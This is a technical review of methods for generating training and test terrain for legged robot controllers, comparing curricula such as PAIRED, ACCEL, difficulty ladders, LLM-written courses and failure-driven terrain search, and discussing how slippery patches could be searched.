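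Plain randomisation does badly even on its own training distribution. Go1 controllers trained on full-difficulty levels solve 3.9% of new levels of the same kind, compared with 13.2% for those trained at a tenth of full difficulty and 19.1% for those from the ladder. Seeing more terrain doesn't make up for falling on nearly every level. In a billion steps, plain randomisation goes through roughly 100,000 different levels, while the ladder uses 256 fixed levels, each at eleven difficulties.

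Selection matters more on held-out terrain. Mixed randomisation is the fairest comparison for the ladder because it also ranges from flat ground to full difficulty but doesn't adjust to the controller's performance. The ladder beats it by 3.3 points on Go1 and 8.6 on Barkour, but by less than half a point on W01-TEK, Go2 and Spot. ACCEL beats easy randomisation on all five robots, by between 2.1 and 10.0 points. So little more than easy levels is needed to train a controller for mild, mixed terrain, but a curriculum that gets harder as the controller improves helps when it has to climb taller steps.

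### Narrow gaps may decide the ranking

Gilewicz and colleagues also measure how large each terrain feature can get, on otherwise flat terrain, before success drops below 50%. Their results for gaps closely match the ranking on random levels, though they don't discuss this link.

| Training levels | Go1: widest gap | Go1: random levels | Barkour: widest gap | Barkour: random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
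| Ladder | 2.1 cm | 62.3% | 1.4 cm | 60.1% |
| Easy randomisation | 2.1 cm | 61.6% | 1.5 cm | 59.5% |
| Mixed randomisation | 2.0 cm | 61.2% | 0 cm | 36.4% |
| ACCEL | 0.8 cm | 53.7% | 1.0 cm | 54.7% |
| Learnability replay | 0.2 cm | 45.1% | 0 cm | 31.1% |
| Plain randomisation | 0 cm | 34.9% | 0 cm | 20.9% |
| PAIRED | 0 cm | 28.9% | 0 cm | 23.0% |

Mixed randomisation is among the best methods on Go1, where its controllers can cross gaps. On Barkour they cannot, and the method solves little more than half as many random levels as the ladder. Of the fourteen methods on Barkour, the six whose controllers can cross some gap solve 51 to 60% of random levels, and the other eight solve 21 to 36%.

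The way the benchmark builds gaps could explain this. Lowering the difficulty makes a gap narrower but leaves it 15 cm deep. The simulation grid turns a narrow ring-shaped gap into separate pits about 10 cm across. The innermost ring is 75 cm from the start, so every successful robot has to cross it. At a quarter of full difficulty, the average gap is 0.75 cm wide and leaves about 14 pits on that ring, or one every 33 cm. A foot can easily land in one, even though the terrain is otherwise mild.

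The same ring has about six pits at a tenth of full difficulty and about 57 at full difficulty, where they nearly merge into a trench. Easy levels may therefore teach a robot to recover from an occasional pit, while levels from the full range may give it no chance to recover. Better general balance could also explain the match between gaps and random levels. But poor balance is unlikely to be why controllers trained with learnability replay struggle with gaps, because on Barkour they handle taller stairs and steeper slopes than those trained with easy randomisation.

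If gaps do decide the ranking, they also help explain why it changes on held-out terrain. Only one of the seven held-out terrain types has trenches, so a controller that can't cross them loses at most a seventh of the total. Much of the apparent general advantage of easy levels on Go1 and Barkour would then be an advantage on gaps alone, a feature the grid has distorted. A rerun without gaps would settle whether they decide the ranking.

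### Why PAIRED does badly

Too little training is not the reason. On Go1, PAIRED's protagonist learned from a billion steps and ACCEL's controller from 786 million.

The protagonist could also have fallen behind the antagonist, so that the levels suited the antagonist instead. One version of PAIRED addresses this by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, but this changes success on the easiest random levels by at most 1.3 points on any robot. When the two controllers imitate each other, results vary widely between robots, with the best scores of any method on Spot but a success rate of 0.2% on Go2.

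The learned generator is a more likely cause. Replacing it with ACCEL's stored and edited levels, still scored by PAIRED's regret, improves held-out results on all five robots, by 3.4 points on Go1 and up to 19.6 on Go2. On average, this hybrid does about as well as ACCEL on held-out terrain. But the replacement also introduces easy levels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the old generator was hard to train or produced terrain that was too difficult.

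The regret score itself seems to cause problems on two of the five robots. The hybrid and ACCEL differ mainly in how they score levels, yet on random levels the hybrid reaches 33.3% on Go1, compared with ACCEL's 53.7%, and 25.4% on Barkour, compared with ACCEL's 54.7%. On the other three robots, the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other.

A possible reason is that the benchmark subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return among 32 copies of the robot. The best of so many attempts owes a lot to luck. With two equally good controllers, and a return of 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise, the estimate should be zero on every level, but it isn't:

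| Both controllers cross | Estimated regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The estimate is highest where both controllers fail about nine times in ten, so it would steer training towards very hard levels, even though easy levels work best on this benchmark. The real reward is graded, which may weaken the effect. Gilewicz and colleagues don't report how often the controllers succeeded on PAIRED's levels, so this explanation remains untested.

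Noise in the regret signal is another possible explanation. Dennis and colleagues found that the protagonist and antagonist learned more complex behaviour when trained on the ordinary reward instead of regret, and suspected that regret is too noisy to learn from. In the quadruped benchmark, both controllers apparently train on the ordinary walking reward, so noise would affect only the choice of levels.

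Regret that no controller can reduce might also contribute. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes an experiment with four simulated walking bodies. On some levels they had to walk while the level distorted their motor commands, and on others they had to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. Training that maximised regret concentrated on the guessing levels, and the resulting controllers failed to walk. A blind quadruped also has to guess where the next pit is, but the antagonist is equally blind, which should cancel some of this regret. The benchmark has no experiment that isolates the effect of irreducible regret.

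### How firm the results are

The curricula rank in a broadly similar order on the easiest random levels for four of the robots, which is some evidence that the ranking isn't due to chance. Spot's ranking is unrelated to the others or even reversed. Spot controllers succeed about 61% of the time on flat ground, close to the limit for a perfect walker, but on no more than 18% of these random levels. The terrain may be too hard for Spot for its results to be very informative about the curricula.

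On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training ended after a billion steps, so a slower method might have overtaken the others with more training. On W01-TEK, nearly all methods levelled off after about 100 million steps.

On Go2, some runs never learned to walk. PAIRED averages only 24.9% on flat ground, where other methods reach more than 60%. Its low score on rough terrain is therefore mostly due to a failure to learn basic walking, so the comparison provides little evidence about the terrain it generates. These failures also increase the spread between seeds, which makes it easier for weak methods to be included in a top group.

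The top groups are based on 260 comparisons with the best method, without a correction for multiple comparisons. Even if all methods were equally good, a 5% threshold would lead to about 13 exclusions by chance, and probably more, because each comparison is with whichever method happened to come out best. The big gaps, such as the one between ACCEL and PAIRED on Go1, don't depend on borderline cases, but the difference between 13 top groups and 11 could.

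Some methods also differ slightly from their published versions. Each column of this ladder is one random setting of all eight terrain parameters instead of a single terrain type, and 32 copies of the robot move up together when at least half of them succeed. Promotion therefore depends on the same success test that decides the final score, which could favour the ladder over methods that score levels by reward. Learnability replay continuously updates its store of levels, whereas Rutherford and colleagues regularly rebuild theirs.

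All the controllers are blind, so the ranking may not hold for perceptive ones, which could see a pit and step over it. Friction isn't one of the eight level parameters, so no curriculum can choose a slippery level, although W01-TEK's training varies friction at random as part of the physics. Gilewicz and colleagues didn't test any of the controllers on a physical robot.

### Good training terrain can be poor test terrain

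Easy randomisation produces some of the most useful training levels in the benchmark, but their steps are at most 8 mm high, so crossing them is weak evidence that a finished controller is robust. PAIRED could be better suited to testing than to training. A tester wants levels that the antagonist crosses reliably and the protagonist doesn't, even if training on them works badly. The benchmark provides no evidence either way, because none of its generators searches against a frozen controller.

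Its closest measure to a fault search is the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the random levels. The researchers pick these levels using four runs on each, then compute the success rate from four separate runs so that bad luck in the first four doesn't lower the result. In their simulation of 2,000 levels, where a robot has exactly a 50% chance of crossing each level on any run, using the same runs for both steps gives a success rate of 19%, while using separate runs gives 49%.

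Go1 controllers trained on the ladder have a 60.9% success rate on the hardest quarter of levels at the lowest test difficulty, compared with 62.3% overall. The true difference is probably larger, because four runs are too few to identify the hardest levels accurately. Even so, this set seems to contain few levels where those controllers reliably fail, so a tester looking for faults would need harder or more specific terrain.

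The full-difficulty levels are more promising, and the benchmark includes a rough check of whether they are passable, which counts a level as solvable if any of the 70 controllers trained for that robot succeeds at least once in four attempts. On Go1, roughly nine in ten full-difficulty levels pass this check, but the best method solves only 19.1% of full-difficulty levels on average, so many of the failures could be faults in the controllers. However, a single success in 280 attempts may be luck, and the robot only has to end a metre from its start, which can mean crossing as little as 25 cm of full-strength terrain. A tester could rerun the successful controllers on those levels and keep only the levels they cross repeatedly.

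## How else can terrain be aimed at the limit of a controller's ability?

Estimating regret requires a second controller or an accurate critic, and on simulated quadrupeds, choosing terrain by regret hasn't clearly outperformed raising the difficulty in steps. Other generators use simpler signals, such as how often the robot succeeds, which obstacles it has already crossed, how fast it is improving, or where it falls.

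Researchers built all of these generators to train controllers. The terrain could also test other controllers for the same robot, because any level the original controller crosses reliably is passable.

### Keeping success within a band

An early example comes from Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain*. They trained a blind controller for ANYmal on simulated hills, steps and stairs. At each time step, their program records *ν* = 1 if the robot is moving in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 m/s, about a third of its top speed. It records *ν* = 0 if the robot is slower or has fallen. The traversability Tr of a terrain with parameters *c* is the average of *ν* when controller *π* walks on it, and its desirability Td is the probability that this average lies in a fixed band:

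Tr(*c*, *π*) = E[*ν*],  Td(*c*, *π*) = P( 0.5 ≤ Tr(*c*, *π*) ≤ 0.9 )

The program estimates this probability by counting runs. Suppose the robot makes ten runs on a staircase, and two score below 0.5, seven score between 0.5 and 0.9, and one scores above 0.9. The staircase then has a desirability of 0.7. Flat ground and a one-metre wall both get values near 0, because nearly every run scores above 0.9 on flat ground and below 0.5 on the wall.

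A particle filter keeps the training terrain inside the band. Each "particle" is one setting of the terrain parameters, and the filter repeats these steps:

1. Train the controller on the current settings, and use the same runs to estimate how desirable each setting is.
2. Draw a new set of settings from the old one, choosing desirable settings more often.
3. Shift each parameter to a neighbouring value with a fixed probability.

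As the controller improves, low stairs become too easy and leave the band, while higher stairs become manageable and enter it. Unlike the ladder, this method doesn't require anyone to order the terrain by difficulty, and its estimates need no extra simulation. Like ACCEL, however, it assumes that similar settings produce similarly difficult terrain.

The definition of *ν* may also favour terrain that slows the robot rather than trips it. If the average covers only the steps up to a fall, a robot that walks briskly for nine seconds and then falls scores close to 1, and the filter treats that terrain as too easy.

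In 2020, Lee and colleagues trained five controllers with their curriculum and five on terrain drawn evenly from the full range. The controllers trained on evenly drawn terrain did substantially worse, as plain randomisation did in the later benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues. Lee and colleagues did not compare their curriculum with a difficulty ladder, which Rudin and colleagues introduced a year later.

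The controller then ran on physical ANYmal robots in mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation, although it had trained only on rigid ground. It drove two robots without a failure through four 60-minute missions in a DARPA underground search competition. Training also used a two-second memory of the robot's movements and a teacher controller with perfect information about the ground. The field tests compared the controller only with a conventional one, so they don't show how much the terrain curriculum contributed.

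The band also works with a frozen controller, since it only requires running the controller. The filter would then collect terrain on which the robot has difficulty but mostly keeps going. It would discard terrain on which the controller always fails, and learnability has the same weakness as a test score. The collected terrain would be suitable for testing another ANYmal controller, because the first one can make progress on it.

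### Stepping stones that get harder with the controller

A particle filter has to cover the parameter space with samples, which is difficult with many parameters. Kim, Oh and colleagues instead trained a neural network to generate the terrain in *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025). Their robot is Raibo, a 27 kg quadruped from the South Korean university KAIST. Its controller receives the positions of the next two footholds for each foot and has to place the feet on them accurately.

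Each training level is a row of ten stepping stones. Six numbers place a stone relative to the one before it, setting its distance, direction, height, rotation and tilt along two axes. A stone can tilt by 90 degrees, which turns it into a wall for the robot to run along. Whether the robot can reach a stone also depends on the two stones before it, because they determine its speed and direction. The generator therefore has to learn the relationships among 19 numbers, six for each of three stones and one that marks the end of the row.

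The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one half of the network compresses a stone's six numbers into a code, and the other half rebuilds the stone from the code and the two previous stones. The training loss is

loss = MSE + 0.04 · KL

where MSE is the squared difference between the original stone and the rebuilt one. KL measures how far the codes are from a standard normal distribution. Keeping them close to it lets the program create new stones later from randomly drawn codes.

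Nothing in this loss rewards the generator for making the robot fail. The competition comes from a schedule around it:

1. Train the controller until it crosses more than 9.3 of the ten stones on average.
2. Retrain the generator on stones that the controller has crossed.
3. Generate new stones from codes with variance 1 + *α*, where *α* starts at 0.7. This spreads the codes about 30% wider than a standard normal distribution and produces more unusual stones.
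4. If the controller crosses fewer than 9.15 stones on average, lower *α* by 0.02 and try again. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Impossible stones can still appear when the generator extrapolates from its examples, but the 9.15 limit keeps them rare. An impossible stone at a random place in the row reduces the number of stones the robot crosses by 5.5 on average, so at most about 15% of levels could contain one. The limit also keeps most levels manageable. If every stone were equally risky, the controller would finish about 85% of the rows, whereas learnability is highest at a success rate of 50%.

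After 30 rounds of retraining, the stones were up to 1.6 m apart and included vertical walls, and the controller reached the last stone in more than 95% of runs. The generator had also learned some of the physics of jumping. When the robot has to jump sideways, the generator tends to tilt the next stone against the jump, which helps the robot brake.

There is little evidence that this generator beats other curricula. Kim and colleagues trained a controller with a curriculum that widened every parameter range in a fixed order. The controller stopped improving at the fifth stage and crossed only 4.3 of ten stones on average. That figure seems to come from the fifth stage's maps, many of which are impossible to cross, so it isn't comparable with 9.15. They compared two adaptive methods, including the particle filter, only on memory and computation, and found both impractical at this size. Their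 estimate for the particle filter assumes that the number of particles multiplies with every added parameter.

In the laboratory, Raibo jumped a 1.3 m gap, 2.7 times the length of its legs, and ran over stepping stones at 4 m/s. A motion-capture system tracked the robot because its own position estimate drifted too much at high speed, and its computer had a height map of the course in advance because its cameras couldn't see many of the footholds. When the researchers placed one stone 15 cm higher than the map indicated, the robot still completed the course in all five attempts.

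Rows from the final generator would make a good test for another Raibo controller, because nearly all of them are passable. They leave out stones that the original controller couldn't cross, even if a better controller could. A smaller or weaker robot might be unable to cross many of the rows, and a controller that takes walking commands would need some way to find the stones.

### Learning progress and predicted difficulty

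Li and colleagues measure how fast the controller is improving. Their method, LP-ACRL, divides training into 600 tasks: every combination of five forward speeds, six turning speeds, five terrain types and four terrain difficulties. For each task *ζ*, the learning progress LP is the latest average reward minus the previous one, and it determines how often the task comes up next:

*P*(*ζ*) = exp(LP(*ζ*)/*β*) / Σ exp(LP(*ζ*′)/*β*)

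The sum covers all tasks, and a smaller *β* concentrates training on fewer of them. Suppose *β* is 1 and there are three tasks. The reward rises by 4 on low stairs and by 1 on high stairs, and doesn't change in front of a wall. Low stairs get about 94% of the training, high stairs 5%, and the wall less than 2%. In simulation, ANYmal D mastered 80% of the 600 tasks within 1,500 training updates, a level that most competing methods hadn't reached after 3,000. A version of the controller ran on the physical robot at up to 2.5 m/s on stairs, slopes and gravel.

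Learning progress can't be used to choose test tasks, because a frozen controller doesn't improve, so every task would come up about equally often. The 600 tasks could still serve as a fixed test for other ANYmal controllers. They cover fast walking on difficult ground, which many tests leave out. However, the tallest stairs are only 20 cm high, and a fixed test wouldn't search for faults between the chosen settings.

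In *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the ground unchanged and search for routes across it. Their method, TACL, uses a neural network to predict how likely the current controller is to fail on one stretch of a route, given the shape of the ground along that stretch and the one before it, and the angle between the two. TACL then moves the route's waypoints until the predicted risk is close to a medium target. The network is retrained as the controller improves, so the same target leads to harder ground. On a map of platforms up to 60 cm high, controllers trained this way climbed up and back down in 94.5% of trials, compared with 39.6% for controllers trained on random routes.

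Liu and colleagues also compared TACL with Extreme Parkour, an earlier training method that uses hand-designed obstacles. The table shows success rates on the hardest version of each obstacle. An epoch is one round of training.

| Obstacle | Extreme Parkour, 5,000 epochs | Extreme Parkour, 50,000 epochs | TACL, 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 96% |
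| Parkour | 81% | 62% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.75% | 84.25% |

TACL's reported advantage of 18.5 percentage points over Extreme Parkour is based on the controllers at the end of training. But Extreme Parkour got worse with long training, and stopping it early would have produced a slightly better controller than TACL's final one. TACL has a clearer advantage when the robot approaches steps from many directions, with a success rate of 98.4% compared with 58.7%. The hand-designed curriculum always sends the robot along the same routes, so the robot gets little practice at other angles.

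Predicted difficulty is well suited to testing. A tester could run a frozen controller on random routes through a map of a building, train the network on the results, and search for routes with a high predicted risk. Some of those routes would be impassable, so the tester would have to check them with a reference controller. The predictions also have to be accurate. TACL's network classified 92.5% of cases correctly from a compressed description of the ground, but only 67.3% from the raw heights.

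The routes from the end of TACL's training could test a different controller on the same map. The trained robot can cross most of them, and they include awkward angles that a hand-made course would probably miss.

### Terrain written as program code

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write obstacle courses for Unitree's Go1 as Python programs. Each program returns a heightfield and eight goals for the robot to reach in order, and has a difficulty setting that changes the size and spacing of the obstacles.

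Training runs for five rounds:

1. The language model, GPT-4o, writes a set of courses based on a description of the task and one example program.
2. Eight controllers train in parallel, each on its own share of the courses.
3. The system runs all eight on every course written so far and keeps the best controller.
4. The language model receives the courses on which that controller trained, together with figures such as its success rate, and writes new variations. The next eight controllers start as copies of the best one.

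A full run takes about 24 hours on eight graphics cards and costs around $15 in language-model fees. A simple check rejects courses that are too high or have too large a height difference, but the courses it accepts may still be impassable.

Liang and colleagues tested the controllers on 20 simulated obstacle courses that the language model had never received, each with ten difficulty levels. The final controllers reached nearly two more goals on average than controllers trained on Extreme Parkour's hand-designed courses. They did almost as well as a controller trained directly on the test courses. Controllers trained on randomly placed ramps and boxes didn't improve at all, although each obstacle was small enough for a well-trained robot to cross.

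These courses would be easy to reuse as a test because any simulator that accepts heightfields can run them. A tester could raise the difficulty until another Go1-sized robot fails. Keeping only the courses that the trained controller completes would ensure that they are passable.

The courses are less useful for finding a particular fault, because the language model receives only summary statistics. A 30% success rate, for example, could result from the robot slipping off ramps or from it misjudging gaps.

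### From a failure record to new terrain

*FCTS*, published in October 2026, describes a method that gives the language model much more detail about a typical failure. The record includes:

- how far the robot got, where it failed, and what ended the run;
- the tilt and heading of its body;
- the ground heights in an 8-by-8-metre area around the failure, and a profile of the ground along the middle of the course;
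- images from the simulator.

The language model uses this record to write three pieces of terrain. One reproduces the failure, one varies the ground but keeps the same difficulty for the robot, and one combines the two. These three pieces make up half of the next training terrain, and the other half comes from earlier rounds so that the controller doesn't lose skills.

Each training run starts from a saved controller and produces a new one. If the program always continued from the latest controller, one bad choice of terrain could spoil everything that followed. *FCTS* therefore arranges the saved controllers in a tree and can return to an earlier one. Starting from the first controller, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

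*S* = *Q* + *k* · √*N*parent / (1 + *N*branch)

until it reaches a controller to train further. *Q* is the best score found so far along the branch, each *N* counts earlier visits, and *k* is a constant. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely tried. With *k* = 0.1 and nine visits to the parent, for example, an untried branch gets a bonus of 0.3, while a branch with five visits gets 0.05.

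To score a new controller, the program trains three temporary copies for two more rounds each and averages how far they typically get on a fixed set of validation terrains. This favors terrain that prepares the robot for later progress, even if it doesn't help immediately. Each saved controller requires six temporary training runs, and the search saved about 25 controllers in 24 hours.

The researchers tested the method in simulation on scans of two real sites. One is covered in debris, and the other has exposed beams with wide gaps. For the debris site, a program laid out eight routes by relief, meaning the height difference within a 40 cm patch of ground. The easiest routes contain steps of up to 32 cm and the hardest up to 87 cm. The researchers chose another three routes there and two at the beam site without using relief. A robot made 512 attempts on each route, with 100 seconds per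 attempt to reach the last waypoint.

The comparison includes Extreme Parkour and two versions of Eurekaverse with a newer language model. One version also gave the model the validation terrain used by *FCTS*, to check whether that information explains the gains. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Route | Extreme Parkour | Eurekaverse | Eurekaverse with validation terrain | *FCTS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
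| Debris by relief, easy | 29.8 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| Debris by relief, medium | 23.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 85.8 |
| Debris by relief, hard | 11.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 44.7 |
| Debris by relief, very hard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Debris chosen directly, easy | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 |
| Debris chosen directly, medium | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 23.8 |
| Debris chosen directly, hard | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 41.4 |
| Beams, medium | 0.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
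| Beams, hard | 10.9 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 27.7 |

On debris, the new method performs far better on every kind of route, and the validation terrain alone does little to narrow the gap. Eurekaverse barely improves on Extreme Parkour there, and does much worse on the hard relief routes. Its clear lead on the benchmark by Liang and colleagues therefore didn't carry over to debris.

On the beam site's medium route, however, Eurekaverse succeeds in 25.0% of attempts and *FCTS* in 10.2%. In the best branch of the search, the robot trained mainly on rubble, ramps, pillars and raised blocks, which may have prepared it better for debris than for beams. But the two versions of Eurekaverse differ by 21.5 percentage points on the same route, although the only change between them was extra information for the language model. Results on a single route may therefore vary a lot from one training run to the next,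 and the attempts reported for each route don't measure this variation.

The researchers also ran a controller on a physical Spot, which crossed a course made of a pallet, a raised block and descending stairs. They don't report a success rate.

### Choosing a controller on the test site

The search produces a collection of saved controllers. Neither site influenced their training, but for each site, the researchers run the controllers on the scanned terrain and select the one that performs best there.

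This selection makes sense for a company that has scanned a site and wants to send a robot there. But it gives *FCTS* an advantage in a comparison of training methods unless the other methods had the same selection, and the paper describes none for them. It could have been done for Eurekaverse, whose original procedure trains 40 controllers over five rounds.

Luck in the selection would explain only a small part of the lead. The figure for each relief level combines 1,024 attempts, so if 25 saved controllers were all equally good, the luckiest would look about 3 points better than it really is.

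Real differences between the controllers could matter much more. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, choosing the early Extreme Parkour controller over the final one would have added 21 points. That wouldn't close the 57-point gap on the medium relief routes, but it could account for most of the 30-point gap on the hard ones. So the method probably trains better controllers for debris, though the improvement may be smaller than the table suggests.

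The comparison would be fairer if the researchers selected each method's controller by its score on the validation terrain, before running anything on the scanned sites, or if they used the site to choose among each method's saved controllers. At the beam site, the selection didn't prevent the loss on the medium route. If the researchers picked one controller for the whole site, they may have accepted a poor result on that route to get a better one on the hard route.

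The methods may also differ in how much training they use. With six temporary runs for each saved controller, 25 saved controllers take about 175 training runs, and the paper doesn't report a comparable figure for the other methods. It also has no experiment removing only the failure record or only the tree search, so the results support the combination but don't show that detailed failure records are the reason it works.

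### Using failure records to test a controller

The scanned routes can test any controller for a robot of similar size, although two sites are too few to show how well simulated terrain represents real ground. On the very hard relief routes, even the best controller fails in 88.6% of attempts, so a failure there is weak evidence of a fault in the controller.

The generated terrain is more specific, because it reproduces the typical failure of one saved controller. It would make a good regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned in a later version of the same controller. An unrelated controller may not have that fault, in which case the terrain is just a difficult course.

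The failure record doesn't depend on training, so a tester could produce one for any frozen controller. The language model could then write variations of the terrain, and the tester would keep the ones where the controller fails most often. To check whether a variation is passable, the tester could train a copy of the controller on it, as *FCTS* does, though a copy that fails to learn may only need more training.

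## Can slippery patches be searched like steps and gaps?

Slippery patches can in principle be searched like steps and gaps, because a few numbers describe a patch and a simulator can change friction as easily as height. But no published study seems to have searched for patches that make a finished walking controller fall. Friction is also harder to search than height, because lowering it often has no effect until a foot slips.

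### When a foot slips

A foot pushes on the ground with a force *F*n perpendicular to the surface and a force *F*t along it. It holds as long as

*F*t ≤ *μ* · *F*n

where *μ* is the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this condition form a cone around the perpendicular, called the friction cone. With a coefficient of 0.5, the cone's sides lean outwards by about 27 degrees, and a foot that pushes at a flatter angle slides.

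A robot of weight *mg* standing on a slope of angle *φ* presses into the ground with a force of *mg* · cos *φ*, while gravity pulls it downhill with a force of *mg* · sin *φ*. To avoid slipping, it needs a friction coefficient of at least the ratio of the two, tan *φ*, which doesn't depend on its weight. An 18-degree slope, the steepest uphill slope in the quadruped benchmark, requires a coefficient of at least 0.32. A coefficient of 0.15 is enough only up to about 8.5 degrees. Shifting the load between feet on the same slope doesn't help, because if one foot takes less of the downhill pull, the others must take more.

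A tester can quickly check for impassable terrain by comparing the steepness of a slope with its friction. If the whole slope is steeper than the friction allows, no controller can keep a robot standing on it, though a running robot might cross a short stretch on momentum.

A robot needs more friction to move than to stand. Braking from 1 m/s to a stop in half a second on level ground is a deceleration of 2 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of 2/9.81, or about 0.20. Turning at 1 m/s on a circle with a radius of 50 cm requires the same coefficient. Doing both at once requires 0.29, because the two forces are at right angles. Braking this hard while walking down an 18-degree slope requires 0.54.

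Even steady walking requires friction, because the legs push on the ground at an angle. In a simple model, the ground's force points from the foot to the robot's centre of mass, so the coefficient of friction must be at least the horizontal distance between them divided by the height of the centre of mass. If that height is 80 cm and the coefficient is 0.15, the foot can be at most 12 cm ahead of or behind the centre of mass. *Footstep Adjustment for Biped Push Recovery on Slippery Surfaces* (2021) describes each gait by the coefficient it requires, and a robot using that gait will slip on ground with a lower coefficient.

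A controller can lower this requirement by walking more cautiously. *Pattern Generation for Walking on Slippery Terrains* (2017) simulates a robot that knows the friction in advance and slows down until it needs less than 0.16. But the slower gait makes the robot more likely to tip over the edge of its foot.

A robot can slip without falling. *On Terrain-Aware Locomotion for Legged Robots* (2022) describes a simulated robot crawling at 0.11 m/s on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, while its controller assumes 1.0. The feet slip only a limited amount. *Dynamic Walking on Slippery Surfaces* (2018) presents two-legged gaits that include planned slipping. A test that counts only falls would therefore miss much of low friction's effect on a robot.

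### One friction value or a map

Researchers commonly give each simulated world a single friction coefficient. Rudin and colleagues, for example, draw one for each robot, and it applies wherever the robot steps. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* includes a terrain class called "flat oil", a level floor with low friction. Gilewicz and colleagues turn off all random variation of the physics in their final tests, so their success rates don't measure performance on slippery ground.

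A friction map instead assigns a friction coefficient to each part of the ground. In *See-Touch-Predict*, Lin, Li and Gao (2025) trained a Go1 to estimate friction in a simulated world of 2,500 squares, each 3 m wide with its own random coefficient between 0.1 and 1.5. The squares are several times longer than the robot, so all four feet are usually on the same surface.

Training can also increase difficulty in stages by lowering friction. In *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for HECTOR, a simulated two-legged robot, on regions with a friction coefficient of either 0.5 or a randomly drawn lower value. When the robot succeeds, it moves to a region where the lower values can drop further, down to 0.05. The controller combines a conventional planner, which computes the forces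 at the feet, with a neural network that corrects the planner's model and adjusts the steps. The table compares this controller with the planner alone, over 100 episodes per setting.

| Lowest friction coefficient | Planner alone | Planner with trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 81% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 74% |

The network has no view of the ground and reacts only once a foot slips. In one run, it shortened the steps by up to a quarter and lifted the feet less. The planner's success rate drops from 81% to 19% as friction falls from 0.15 to 0.10, so a test at a few widely spaced values could easily miss the point where the planner starts to fail. The ladder only lowers friction, without a search for the places where low friction would do the most harm.

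The planner's friction limit could cause a fault that depends on direction. It limits the forward and sideways forces separately, each to *μ* times the perpendicular force. A diagonal push can reach both limits at once, making it 41% larger than the friction cone allows. The foot could then slip even if the planner has the correct coefficient. A search that varies both friction and walking commands might find this, but a test in which the robot only walks straight ahead probably wouldn't.

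### Describing a patch

A rectangular patch needs five numbers: two for its position, two for its length and width, and one for its friction coefficient. Four patches take 20 numbers, fewer than the 64 in the Cassie search. The program also has to set the foot's friction correctly, because simulators can compute the friction of a contact from one value for the foot and one for the ground. If the simulator uses the larger value, an oily patch has no effect under a high-friction foot.

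The search has to place the patch where a foot will land. If a foot comes down every 40 cm along its track, it misses a 10 cm patch three times out of four. Footsteps also shift from run to run, so larger patches give more consistent results. The generator could also place each patch just ahead of a foot, as He and colleagues do with bumps. Unlike adding a bump, adding a patch at the last moment doesn't contradict any height the robot has already measured.

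Friction also gives the search less guidance than height does. Suppose a robot never needs a coefficient above 0.35. Lowering the floor from 0.6 to 0.4 then changes nothing about how it walks, and a search that measures trunk height or heading error can't tell that it is getting closer to a fall. The simulator knows the forces at each foot, however, so the search can use the smallest safety margin in the run:

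margin = min( *μ* − *F*t / *F*n )

The minimum covers every moment when a foot is on the ground. In this example, the margin shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 before anything slips. A single run on a high-friction floor also shows where the robot needs the most friction, which is a good place for the first patch. Once the foot slides, the margin stays at zero, and the search can switch to the distance the foot slides.

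### Why a patch can be worse than a slippery floor

*Two-layer adaptive trajectory tracking controller for quadruped robots on slippery terrains* (2023) counts partly slippery ground, caused by mud, water, oil or ice, among the most frequent problems for legged robots. Such ground is difficult partly because the robot has little time to adapt. On a uniformly slippery floor, the first small slips reveal the low friction while the robot is still moving slowly. *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild* (2023) reports that a real quadruped stepping onto oiled plastic sheets switched to a cautious gait and barely lifted its feet. If only one step lands on oil, this change may come too late.

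Uneven friction can also turn the robot. Suppose a robot brakes with two diagonally opposite feet, each 15 cm from its centre line and pushing back with 40 N. If one foot lands on oil and can supply only 10 N, the total braking force drops to 50 N and the imbalance twists the body with a torque of 4.5 N·m. On a floor that is oily everywhere, both feet supply 10 N, so the robot takes longer to stop but this twist disappears.

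A third problem is the return to normal ground. *Dynamic Locomotion on Slippery Ground* (Jenelten, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller for ANYmal that detects a slipping foot and stiffens the leg. It also halves the friction it assumes for that leg, then restores the usual value after the leg has spent more than 0.5 seconds in stable contact. If slippery patches were spaced so that the leg reached each one just after this reset, the controller would assume normal friction every time. Randomly placed patches would rarely have this spacing.

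Still, a slippery patch is not always worse than uniform ice. When one foot slides on a patch, the other three can often hold the robot if they are on good ground, but they can't if they are on ice too.

### What a perceptive controller can sense

Most perceptive controllers in these studies receive only the height of the ground ahead. A film of oil has practically no height, so a dry floor and an oily one give the controller the same measurements. The controller can therefore react only after the slip begins, like a blind controller.

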